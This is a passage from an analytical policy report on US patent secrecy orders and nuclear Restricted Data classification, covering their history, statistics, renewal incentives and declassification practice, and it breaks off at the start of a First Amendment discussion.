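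Wilfully breaking a secrecy order is a crime. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the maximum fine and prison term in 1980 were still those Congress had set in 1941. A Justice Department witness testified in 1980 that nobody had ever been prosecuted for breaking an order. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned from the time of the breach, and the inventor then loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention.

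### Filing abroad

Inventors still need a licence, first required by Congress in 1941, to file abroad for inventions made in the United States. Filing an American application counts as a request for the licence. If six months pass without a secrecy order, the inventor can file abroad without a licence. Anyone who files abroad without permission can lose the right to an American patent.

Most of the paperwork under the Act comes from this rule. The 2025 notice forecast 6,948 petitions a year from people who want a quick licence and have no matching American application, and another 144 from people who filed abroad by mistake and want forgiveness. Licensing is routine and has a fast track, but the USPTO does not accept secrecy petitions electronically. According to its *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), their sensitivity and low number make them uneconomic to automate.

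### Compensation

An inventor who wants compensation applies to the agency that asked for the order, and the two can agree on a full settlement for the damage, the government's use of the invention, or both. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of the amount it considers just, and the inventor can sue. The inventor can also wait until the order ends and the patent issues, and then sue (in 1980, in the Court of Claims).

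The right begins only when the Patent Office notifies the inventor that it would grant a patent if not for the order. Agencies do not have to consider patentability when they ask for secrecy. An inventor whose idea turns out to be unpatentable can therefore spend years under an order with no claim under this provision.

The House Committee on Government Operations found that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. The Patent Advisory Board and its predecessor had requested 41,432 orders since 1940, about 1,400 for every claim. The Defense Department had denied ten claims, settled three before litigation and settled five during it. Congress had passed a private relief bill, a law benefiting a single person, for one inventor. Five claims were in litigation and the rest were pending. The Department of Energy's compensation board had considered two claims involving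 secrecy orders. It rejected one and settled the other, which also included claims under the Atomic Energy Act, for $120,000.

The ratio alone does not prove that the remedy failed, because many orders covered inventions by government employees or contractors who had lost nothing. The way agencies handled claims is stronger evidence. Defence agencies told the committee's staff that they paid nothing for secrecy when the government was the only intended customer and had not used the invention. An inventor who hoped to sell to civilians had to show what the invention would have earned, but the order barred the inventor from discussing it with those customers.

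The large payments went mostly to large companies. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for a radar invention that had been secret from 1941 to 1945, and the government agreed to pay licence fees for another twelve years. General Electric settled a similar case in 1977 for $400,000, plus $875,000 for a licence. Both settlements covered patent infringement as well as secrecy, and Army lawyers said that secrecy was often a small part of the total. Otto Halpern, a physicist who developed a coating that hid objects from radar, had to sue for the $305,000 he received in about 1959. Moore sued the government for using his invention without permission, rather than claiming under the Act, and was waiting for a decision in 1980.

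The committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real", and Nestor still relied on that judgment in 2026. The judgment is hard to test, partly because neither the Patent Office nor the Patent Advisory Board tracked compensation. The board had to collect the 1980 figures from the agencies for the hearings.

### John Doe orders

The secrecy orders that raise the hardest questions are those on people like Moore, who have no connection with the government. The number of new John Doe orders is small and erratic. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported 21 in fiscal 2013. Its later reports gave 39 for fiscal 2017 and, in a post from the Federation of American Scientists (2018), 43 for fiscal 2018. More recent figures from the Federation of American Scientists show how John Doe orders compare with other new orders:

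| Fiscal year | New orders | Type I | Type II | Type III | From outside the Defense Department | John Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 34 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 56 | 0 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 84 | 8 | 26 | 7 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 145 | 103 | 102 | 6 | 0 |

The John Doe orders are a subset of the new orders. They averaged about 15 a year over the five years, or one for every 40,000 patent applications. Many are probably Type I, the milder kind. In 2020 only 11 new orders were not Type I, so at least 10 of that year's 21 John Doe orders must have been Type I.

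The zero for 2024 is hard to believe, because agencies imposed 102 Type III orders that year, the usual type for an inventor who has no security agreement with the Defense Department. Some of those orders may have gone to companies or universities whose inventions the government partly owned. The Patent Office may also have changed how it counts private inventors, since the number fell from 29 to 1 between 2021 and 2022 while Type III orders rose. *Your patent sucks*, an online video about secrecy orders, reports 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025, but this figure is less well documented than the others.

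The Patent Office can grant a patent once the secrecy order ends, but it is unclear how often it does. When the Federation asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had been patented, the office said it had no record of any.

### Inventors who never file

The Act applies only to people who seek a patent, so it does not cover an inventor who publishes a discovery in a journal, posts it online or keeps it as a trade secret, however dangerous the discovery. After a 1978 dispute over secrecy orders on cryptography, the director of the National Security Agency said that if one of the inventors had chosen to publish in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Other laws may still apply, such as the Atomic Energy Act, which requires inventors to report certain nuclear inventions.

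An inventor can also publish before filing, because American law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply for a patent. Since 2013 the America Invents Act has extended this to more kinds of disclosure abroad. Nestor argues that this has made secrecy orders less effective, because an invention may already be public when an examiner first sees it. She may overstate the change, since many other countries have much stricter rules on earlier disclosure, and an inventor who wants foreign patents still has good reason to file first.

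The Act therefore mainly affects people who want to sell their inventions. A company needs a patent, or some other protection, before it can safely show an invention to customers and investors. A researcher can get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and the Act has no procedure for reviewing papers before publication.

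## Why secrecy orders outlast their reasons

A secrecy order expires after a year unless the agency that asked for it has it renewed, and agencies renew almost all of them. At the end of fiscal year 2024, in September, 6,471 orders were in force, and at least 94 percent of them dated from earlier fiscal years. The total can grow because agencies impose more orders or because they lift fewer.

### The number of orders in force

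In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations published the longest run of early figures on secrecy orders, but accounts disagree about the first figure. At the August 1951 hearing on the Invention Secrecy Act, an Army witness put the number of orders at "approximately 2,395", and a Patent Office witness guessed some 3,000. Committee staff examined the Patent Office's files in July 1980 and found that 3,435 orders had been in force three weeks before the hearing. The staff's count is better because the Patent Office issued every order and kept the records. The Army witness may have counted only the orders that the military's patent board had requested. In June 1945 the board had accounted for 4,703 of 8,152 orders, and other agencies for the rest.

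The number of secrecy orders in effect rose to 6,149 by the end of 1958, fell to 4,503 by the end of 1963, and stayed between about 4,100 and 5,100 until 1978. In 1980 it was around 3,500, which the committee thought was the lowest since the summer of 1951. It had risen to 5,909 in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and fallen to 5,002 in 2007. It has risen every year since.

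The recent figures are public mainly because the Federation of American Scientists requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. Steven Aftergood, who maintains the Federation's records, reported the figures in the first two rows below in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008* (Aftergood, 2008) and in Aftergood (2009). Most of the others come from the Federation's later reports, including Federation of American Scientists (2016). The last column divides the number of orders lifted during the year by the number in force at the start of that year.

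| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 68 | 47 | 5,023 | 0.94% |
| 2009 | 103 | 45 | 5,081 | 0.90% |
| 2013 | 139 | 21 | 5,445 | 0.39% |
| 2014 | 97 | 22 | 5,520 | 0.40% |
| 2016 | 121 | 20 | 5,680 | 0.36% |
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 | 0.49% |
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | 1.33% |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
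| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |
| 2025 (reported) | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 0.46% |

Each year's total follows from the one before. Fiscal 2024 began with 6,155 orders, and agencies added 356 and lifted 40, which leaves 6,471.

The 2025 row is less certain, because the Federation's table ends with 2024. The 2025 figures appear in *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article dated more than a year before fiscal 2025 ended. A patent attorney also gives the total of 6,543 in the video *Your patent sucks*. Neither cites a source, but the numbers add up exactly (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543), so they probably come from a Patent Office release.

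### How long an order lasts

From fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025, agencies imposed 731 secrecy orders and lifted 103. An average of about 6,100 orders were in force at the start of each year, so agencies lifted about 0.34 percent of them annually. If every order had that chance of ending each year, the average order would last about 300 years.

This is not a forecast, because the law behind the oldest orders dates only from 1940 and the rate at which agencies lift orders has changed a great deal. Between the end of 1958 and the end of 1963, the total fell by 1,646. Agencies must therefore have lifted about 330 orders a year, or around 6 percent of the total, and more once new orders are counted. A 1980 House report said agencies issued an average of 300 new orders a year. If that average held from 1964 to 1977, agencies lifted about 7 percent of orders a year, and the average order lasted about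 14 years.

Some secrecy orders are also more likely to end than others. In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, the economists de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023) identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had once been under secrecy orders. The most common length of an order was one year, and the average was about four. Their sample leaves out every order still in force and every invention that never became a patent, so it is weighted toward short orders. Suppose that half of all new orders end within a few years and the other half last for decades. The long ones would accumulate until most active orders were ones that agencies rarely lift. The share of all active orders that end each year would then be very low, even though a new order still had a fair chance of ending soon.

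This can be only part of the explanation for recent years, because short orders also seem to have become rarer. Agencies lifted no orders in fiscal 2021, although they had imposed 45 the year before. The total is also far from levelling off. If agencies kept imposing 146 orders a year, the average since 2021, and lifting 0.34 percent of the total each year, it would stop growing only at about 43,000.

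### The 356 new orders of 2024

The jump in new orders in 2024 came from the military. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy requested 168 new orders, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force requested 113, up from 43. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), a Pentagon office, requested 46, up from 2. Type II orders, which cover classified inventions, rose from 8 to 103. The reported number of John Doe orders was zero. That figure is doubtful, but most of the increase clearly involved inventions with some connection to the government.

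The figures come without an explanation, but agencies may have been clearing a backlog. New orders averaged 111 a year in the eight years between 2008 and 2018 for which the Federation reported them, but only 80 a year from 2020 to 2023, a shortfall of about 125 over four years. A backlog of that size would explain roughly half of the 2024 excess of about 245.

A change in procedure could explain some of the rest. According to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*, the Patent Office sends applications to DTSA, which circulates them within the Defense Department through an electronic case system. A rise from 2 to 46 requests in one year looks more like a change in how DTSA handled or recorded cases than in what people were inventing. Defence research may also have produced more sensitive inventions, but new orders would then probably have stayed high, and only 102 were reported for 2025. The filing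 dates of the 356 applications would help settle the matter, since a backlog would show up as a cluster from 2020 to 2022.

### The emergency that ended in 1978

The one-year limit on secrecy orders had no effect until 1979, because a clause kept every order in force during a national emergency and for six months afterwards. The clause first appeared in the draft of 21 August 1951. L. James Harris, the House subcommittee's lawyer, told members that the country was already in an emergency and that they could re-examine the clause "at some later date". Representative Robert Ramsey said that patents might stay secret for years, and Paul Rose, the patent lawyers' witness, agreed.

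The national emergency Truman proclaimed during the Korean War lasted 25 years longer than the fighting. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended it in September 1978, and the automatic extension of secrecy orders ended six months later, on 14 March 1979. Until then, an order from 1940 could remain in force without anyone reviewing the file again. In 1980 the Justice Department was still sponsoring three orders on inventions by FBI employees from 1952 and 1953.

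During those six months the defence agencies had to review each order and decide whether to keep it, for the first time since the mass rescission of 1945. They renewed 3,300 orders. Since 4,109 had been in force at the start of 1978, at least 800, or about one in five, ended within fifteen months. The National Security Agency had begun its review early. It lifted 62 orders in one year, and by 1980 it had seven left, six of them on code-related inventions more than 40 years old.

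The emergency clause explains how orders could go so long without review, but not why they last so long now. Agencies lifted orders many times faster in the 1960s, when no rule required review, than they have since 2021 under yearly renewal. Congress has never repealed the clause, so an emergency could in principle suspend yearly renewal again. Presidents have declared many emergencies since 1979, but the USPTO's 2025 notice still gives the term of an order as one year.

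### Who decides on renewal

To renew an order, the agency notifies the Commissioner of Patents that it has made "an affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. For a private invention, this test is looser than the one for the original order.

In fiscal 2024 agencies had about 6,100 orders to renew, or roughly 25 per working day. M. O. Hayes, the Navy lawyer who opposed yearly renewal in 1951, thought ten a day too many for engineers with other work. The work is now spread over several agencies, and many renewals may be easy, but at this pace agencies can take a fresh look at the technology in few cases. The chairman of the Patent Advisory Board testified in 1980 that orders on applications under seal were renewed automatically, without review.

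Lifting an order took more agreement than imposing one. In 1980 a single armed service could request an order through the board, but the Army, Navy and Air Force all had to approve before the board would ask for it to be lifted.

A single objector could keep a secrecy order in place for years, as happened with an application by William Butement and two co-inventors. In June 1949 the board received a petition to lift the order because a matching foreign patent had been issued. By May 1951 the vote stood at eight to one in favour of granting the petition, but the board went back to the Army Ordnance Department for better reasons to keep the order. Ordnance repeated its position and added that whichever agency ordered publication would be responsible "for any repercussions". The Patent Office did not lift the order until January 1959.

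Ordnance's warning makes it fairly clear why officials have an incentive to renew orders. An official may take the blame for lifting an order if the invention turns up in an enemy weapon, but runs little risk by renewing it, because few outsiders know what the order covers. Renewal also costs the government little, since it can go on using the invention and pays the inventor only after a successful claim, which is rare.

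Some companies had reason to accept a long secrecy order. In December 1943 an official of the Petroleum Administration for War pointed out that many owners were licensing their secret inventions and presumably collecting royalties. Patents then ran for 17 years from the date of issue, so an order that delayed the patent also extended the owner's monopoly.

Inventors who object to a secrecy order have no recourse outside the government except to sue for compensation, and by 1980 no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

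### The Conductron tiles

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that are already classified, and the people who run the system treat the two kinds of secrecy as one. According to a letter the Patent Advisory Board was considering in July 1980, an order stays in effect "while any portion of the application is classified", and the agency requests rescission once the application becomes unclassified. An order on a contractor's invention should therefore last as long as the classification does, however slow officials are to declassify it, but it can also last longer.

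In November 1963 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on Conductron Corporation's application for magnetic tiles that absorbed radar waves, which the company made for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force had classified the tiles themselves as "Confidential", apparently because a laboratory could have worked out their effect on radar from a sample. This made the scrap classified too, and by June 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of it. Only a high-temperature blast furnace could destroy the material, and the furnace would have become classified as well, because molten residue would have stuck to its walls. The Air Force faced a bill of around $650,000 to dispose of the waste tiles at its various locations.

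It declassified the tiles in September 1970, citing the disposal problem, the time that had passed and the state of the technology. The secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force for nearly four and a half more years, until February 1975. Conductron had told the Air Force in 1970 that the material would be ideal for antenna design and for anechoic chambers (test rooms that absorb radio waves). It also complained that it could not tell most engineers in government and industry that the material existed. The patent came out in February 1976, after McDonnell Douglas had bought the company.

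The application may have needed protection for longer than the tiles, because a patent application explains how to make a thing and a sample may not reveal that. In 1950 the Navy's patent counsel said of a secret ship paint that he could safely hand anyone a barrel of it, but that the application was "a book which tells the complete story". The House committee recorded no such reason for Conductron's order, and the simpler explanation is that the Air Force was losing money on classified scrap but not on the secrecy order.

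### Whether the inventions stay dangerous

Orders may also last because the inventions remain dangerous. Most orders cover work by the government and its contractors, much of it on weapons, and a good way to hide an aircraft from radar can matter for decades. This could explain the low rate of rescission, since agencies may lift the easy cases quickly and be left with the hard ones. When the total number of orders reached a twenty-year high in 2014, the Federation of American Scientists was unsure whether the cause was more innovation in sensitive fields or more restrictive agencies.

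Agencies lifted 77 secrecy orders in fiscal 2018 and none in fiscal 2021. The danger posed by the inventions probably did not change enough to explain the whole difference, which probably reflects how much attention the agencies gave to reviewing the orders.

The review of 1978 and 1979 is better evidence, because the agencies had to look at every order while the Cold War continued. If they had kept lifting orders at about 7 percent a year, roughly 350 would have ended in those fifteen months anyway. At least 800 did, so the review probably ended about one in ten of the orders that would otherwise have continued. The agencies therefore judged that most orders still had a reason behind them and that a substantial minority did not, though outsiders cannot say whether they were right.

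Three kinds of evidence would help to separate danger from inertia:

- **The ages of the orders.** A total made up largely of orders from the last ten or fifteen years would be much easier to defend than one full of orders from the 1980s.
- **The delay between declassification and rescission.** If danger is what keeps orders in force, they should end soon after officials declassify the subject.
- **A random sample of old orders, checked against public knowledge.** Outside experts with security clearances could look for the same inventions in later patents, journals and products. De Rassenfosse and colleagues used software that finds patents with similar texts, and a cleared reviewer could run a search of this kind on secret applications without publishing them.

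The Patent Office's published figures contain none of this. They give totals, sponsors and types of order.

### The recommendations of 1980 and the inquiry of 2012

The House committee had recommended that the Patent Office give Congress some of this evidence in an annual report. The report would cover the number of orders issued and renewed, the agencies responsible for them and the cost of the system, and would list orders more than ten years old by age.

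The committee's recommendations to Congress went further. It wanted Congress to state why secrecy was necessary in peacetime, strengthen the right to compensation, and replace the agency head's opinion with a more demonstrable standard of damage to the national defence. It proposed either that agency heads personally request each order or that someone have the power to review and cancel requests. It also wanted to curb the agencies' power to write their own rules, which had led to the requirement that all three services approve a rescission. None of its proposals would have set a maximum term for an order or repealed the emergency clause.

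The central proposals failed. Under the law as the USPTO described it in the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner must still issue a secrecy order based on an agency head's opinion. The reform that did take hold was one the National Security Agency imposed on itself. After two embarrassing cases in 1978, it required a board of its most senior employees to agree before it requested a secrecy order. The agency requested none from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2023 and two in fiscal 2024, although it may protect inventions in other ways, such as never filing for a patent.

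In April 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comments on whether the United States should also withhold patent applications that would be "detrimental to the nation's economic security", according to the notice quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The worry is understandable because foreign competitors can read published applications.

A secrecy order would have been a poor remedy, because delaying patents and sales could have hurt the American companies the policy was supposed to help. Orders issued for economic reasons would also have been harder to end, because an invention may be useful to a foreign competitor for as long as it has any value, whereas a weapon can become obsolete or widely known. National security is still the only ground for an order.

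## How nuclear information is released, and why it is slow

Restricted Data stays secret until officials decide to remove it from the category, even if everyone forgets about it, whereas a secrecy order on a patent application lapses if the agency forgets to renew it.

### The ways out of Restricted Data

Officials can release information or move it into one of two other classified categories. Since 2013, they have also been able to return some of the moved information to its original category.

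| Decision | Who must agree | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassification | Energy Department | Publication poses no "undue risk" to defence and security | Unclassified |
| Declassification of information mainly about the military use of weapons | Energy and Defense Departments, or the President if they disagree | Publication poses no "unreasonable risk" | Unclassified |
| Transfer to Formerly Restricted Data | Energy and Defense Departments | Mainly about military use, and safe under the rules for other defence secrets | Still classified |
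| Transfer to Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Energy Department and Director of National Intelligence | About another country's nuclear programme, needed for intelligence work, and safe under the rules for other defence secrets | Still classified |
| Return to Restricted Data | The same two agencies that agreed to the transfer | The reason for the transfer has gone or weakened, and a return would protect the information better and serve national security | Restricted Data |

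The transfers widen access within the government. Quist explains that military personnel can see Formerly Restricted Data with their military clearances, without the special clearance that nuclear information otherwise requires. The foreign category similarly widens access for intelligence work, but it excludes information on the British and Canadian programmes.

Quist treats "undue risk" and "unreasonable risk" as separate tests, but officials apply the same criteria to both, so in practice the requirement that two departments agree probably matters more than the wording. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the Energy Department's rules in the government's online eCFR, lists these criteria as of July 2026. Officials consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, and whether publishing it would expose American weapons to countermeasures, help another country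 or a terrorist group build a bomb, or harm foreign relations. They weigh these considerations against the benefits to public discussion and economic growth, and any savings to government programmes.

The rules require the department to review its classification guides at least every five years. Anyone can also propose in writing that a topic be declassified, but the rules set no deadline for an answer. A leak does not automatically declassify information, but officials will consider releasing it if the leak is credible enough.

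### Why old records stay closed

President Clinton's 1995 order on ordinary classification required officials to try to set a date or event for release when they classified something. It also provided for the automatic declassification of historically valuable records more than 25 years old, with some exceptions. The order exempted Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data from all of its provisions, and under the current rules, documents containing either are never automatically declassified.

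Congress added another barrier in 1996 and restated it in December 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release*, the Secretary of Energy must have the department's documents on national security checked for Restricted Data before release. The Secretary may not carry out automatic declassification if it could release documents containing Restricted Data.

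These rules slow the release even of records that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, because someone has to review a record to find that out. In fiscal 2000 the Department of Energy reviewed 664,274 pages of its own records under the 1995 order, according to its *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001). The department cleared 89 percent of the pages, and less than one percent contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data.

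Even after officials declassify a fact, documents that mention it may stay closed because they may also contain facts that are still secret, so a reviewer has to go through each one. In the mid-1990s about 200 people in the department had the authority to declassify, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found the process poorly suited to releasing documents in large numbers.

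For decades the public also seldom heard when officials declassified nuclear information. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) explains that news of a decision usually went only to the classification officers who needed it. Scientists who learned that their subject had been declassified could publish, but outsiders had no list of decisions to consult. The department compiled the first such list in June 1994 by searching half a century of files.

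### The releases of the 1940s and 1950s

Even so, nuclear secrecy covers much less than it once did. The first releases predated the Atomic Energy Act. In November 1945 General Groves, under pressure from universities and industry, asked his wartime science adviser Richard Tolman to work out what the Manhattan Project could publish. Tolman's committee produced a declassification guide, which Groves accepted and issued in March 1946. American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington in November 1947 to revise it, and the new version came out in March 1948.

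These early decisions mainly released basic science, such as nuclear chemistry, metallurgy and physics. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, officials concentrated on commercial uses of atomic energy. The 1954 Act gave companies controlled access that did not extend to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission began issuing access permits in April 1955, and a new, more limited clearance let company employees read the less sensitive material.

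The Commission could open a whole subject quickly, as it did with controlled fusion, the attempt to get power from the reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb. In 1955 it had disclosed only its interest in fusion reactors and the names of the sites where people worked on them. In 1959 it declassified all information on the programme.

By the 1990s, almost no information about producing nuclear energy was still Restricted Data. Under the current rules, information about civilian power reactors is presumed unclassified, except for uranium enrichment technology. The Commission and its successors released the information piece by piece, without Congress having to narrow the definition of Restricted Data, and industry had a strong commercial reason to keep asking. Weapons information had no comparable group of customers, and the Energy Department acknowledges that the Cold War held back releases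 on weapons and isotope separation in the 1970s and 1980s.

### O'Leary's openness programme

Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Secretary of Energy, announced an Openness Initiative on 7 December 1993 "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy", as the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) reports. She revealed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation into the environment. She disclosed information on plutonium production and stocks and the amount of mercury used in making weapons. A second round of disclosures in June 1994 covered nuclear materials, testing and the weapons stockpile.

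In February 1995 the Department of Energy began what it called the first comprehensive review of nuclear classification since Tolman's. Albert Narath, an executive at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and more than 80 specialists from the Energy and Defense Departments went through some 50 headquarters classification guides. The department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recommended declassifying 62 topics but protecting 137 others more strictly. Narath's group thought that no nuclear weapon design is ever obsolete, because an old design would still be useful to a country or terrorist group that had none.

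The department later counted 72 technical recommendations, perhaps because it split some topics when implementing them. By the end of 2000 it had fully implemented 45 and approved another 18, whose guides were awaiting publication. Five were still under review by several agencies, and it had dropped four. The department had therefore approved almost nine in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system never releases anything.

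The group's proposals to change the Act were much less successful. It wanted to change the definition of Restricted Data from "all data" on the listed subjects to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy" on those subjects. That would have ended the born-secret reading, which the group blamed for an environment of overclassification. The National Academy of Sciences and an internal department study also recommended the change, but Congress has not made it.

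The group also asked Congress to let the Secretary reclassify topics that the department had already released. It argued that officials were timid about declassifying because they could not correct a mistake. The argument has some force, but reclassifying information does little good once it has spread, so the power would mostly have helped with topics that few people had noticed.

### The slowdown after 2000

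Declassification slowed soon after the department had dealt with the review. In January 2001 the department noted that declassification decisions had already become much less frequent, and it expected this to continue. It marked the next edition of its list of declassified information, dated January 2002, "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. The public got that edition only in 2009, after a Freedom of Information Act request described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009).

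The Department of Energy issued twenty declassification decisions between April 2011 and March 2015, about five a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapon Declassification Decisions, 2011-2015*. One released the total amount of thorium at the department's sites. The federation's *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions* describes "a handful" of decisions each year, including one in 2018 about a planned shipment of plutonium.

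These counts measure openness only roughly, because one decision can open thousands of documents and another almost none. The pace was also likely to slow once the review had cleared the obvious cases. Still, a rate of five a year suggests that officials were mostly responding to particular needs, which is how the department described its practice before 1995.

### Searching the archives again

As agencies prepared to open their old files under Clinton's 1995 order, Congress worried that they would also release nuclear secrets. A law of October 1998 required the Secretary of Energy and the Archivist of the United States to write a plan to prevent this. Reviewers would have to search records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any.

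The 1998 law covered only files that agencies had not yet reviewed. In 1999 Congress extended it to records that agencies had already found suitable for release, including some that were open to researchers. Open files stayed available while the department checked them, and it withdrew only the records in which it found nuclear information. It audited a random selection from each group of files, and a larger one if the subject or agency was more closely connected to nuclear weapons. In 2000 it examined 100 million of the more than one billion eligible pages.

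By February 2000 the Department of Energy had examined 52 million pages from other agencies and found only 25 documents that should not have been released. They contained about 40 pages of secret nuclear information, or roughly one page in 1.3 million examined. Some of it concerned weapon components, but the department's examples also included the cost of fissile materials.

Another search, which the Department of Energy reported to Congress, found 489 documents in about 1.28 million pages at the National Archives. This was about one document for every 2,600 pages, compared with one for every two million in the earlier search. The department was probably searching records more likely to contain such documents by then. Congress therefore had a real problem, but it was concentrated in a small part of the records, and the law required checks on nearly all of them.

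### Moving information back into Restricted Data

On 4 August 2011 Secretary of Energy Steven Chu asked Congress to let his department move information from Formerly Restricted Data back into Restricted Data. In his letter, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, he wrote that some Formerly Restricted Data contained "sensitive nuclear weapons design information" that needed stronger protection. An official from his department had told an advisory board the year before that the category included designs for arming and fuzing weapons and for preventing their unauthorised use. Officials had transferred this information so that the military and intelligence agencies could work with it, and the Act gave them no way to reverse the transfer.

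The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee both took up the proposal in 2012, and it became law on 2 January 2013 as part of the annual defence act. It allows the return of information on foreign programmes and of weapon design information in Formerly Restricted Data. The department's regulation on returns does not repeat the U.S. Code's restriction of Formerly Restricted Data returns to weapon design.

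The public lost very little from the change, because the information was classified both before and after it. Aftergood thought the change might help to abolish Formerly Restricted Data (*Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, 2012). Officials could return the most sensitive information to Restricted Data, release the least sensitive, such as the locations of nuclear depots that no longer exist, and move the rest into ordinary classification. Narath's group had also wanted to abolish the category, because it found the joint decisions cumbersome and the name confusing.

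Aftergood expected this to require White House leadership, since both departments would have to agree to each removal. The category still existed in July 2026. So far officials have gained the power to tighten protection, but the simplification that was supposed to follow has not happened. The 2013 change also did not address the problem of timidity, because it does not apply to information that officials have already declassified.

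### Nuclear secrecy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's push for civilian nuclear power has mostly not addressed secrecy. The tasks listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) are about faster approval and less environmental review. By 4 July 2026 four advanced test reactors had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026). Reactor developers had little need for new declassification because officials had released most of the information in their field decades earlier.

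In April 2025, as part of a wider campaign against energy regulation, President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations, including those issued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published on 29 May, would have made the classification regulations expire after five years unless the department extended them. It gave most of the other affected regulations one year, but allowed more time for those that protect classified information, personnel and nuclear materials.

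The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving objections. Some commenters feared that regulations could expire without the promised public consultation, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal was still pending, and the department had set no date for deciding on it.

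If the classification regulations expired, nuclear information would not become public, because the Act would still make it secret. The public would also lose the parts of the regulations that limit secrecy, including the review of guides every five years, the list of subjects presumed unclassified and the rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private work. Congress would have to set any expiry date on the secrecy itself.

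Officials can also withhold nuclear information that is not classified. In July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists reported in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, had blacked out all the text in the unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium before releasing it.

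### The size of the stockpile

The number of warheads in the American stockpile is Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense Departments must both agree to release it. In 1992 Congress gave the President a separate power to publish stockpile information if Russia and other former Soviet republics agreed to do the same. It repealed this power two years later.

In 2010 the Defense Department disclosed the size of the nuclear stockpile up to September 2009. When the Federation of American Scientists later asked for the current number, the department refused because that number was classified. The 2010 release covered only particular years, so each new year's total needed its own decision to declassify it.

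The government released totals for several later years, including 3,822 warheads for September 2017. On 1 October 2018 the Federation of American Scientists used the public petition procedure to ask for that year's number. The Energy Department refused by letter in April 2019, giving no reason beyond "careful consideration". The Federation's *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* attributes the decision to the Defense Department. An enemy would probably have learned little from the 2018 figure that it could not have guessed from the 2017 one.

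The State Department published the 2018 warhead total, 3,785, in October 2021, under a new administration, along with the totals for 2019 and 2020. In July 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration reported 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), outside researchers estimated about 1,770 deployed warheads and 1,930 in storage, or some 3,700 in all. Older numbers can be harder to get. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification of Nuclear Warhead Build Rate Sought*, the government had released the number of warheads built each year only for 1945 to 1961 when the Federation petitioned for the rest of the Cold War.

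## Why the courts have never settled the constitutional question

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act violates the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Officials decide petitions to release a nuclear secret or lift a secrecy order, and these petitions do not challenge the government's power to silence private people about their own ideas.

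### The test for prior restraints

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published. The English jurist William Blackstone, whose commentaries shaped early American law, thought press freedom meant only freedom from such bans, so the state could still punish a writer after publication. American courts now protect most speech from punishment too, but they remain more suspicious of prior restraints, because a ban can suppress speech that a court would have found lawful.

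In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an injunction against a newspaper accused of defamation. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for a few exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops.

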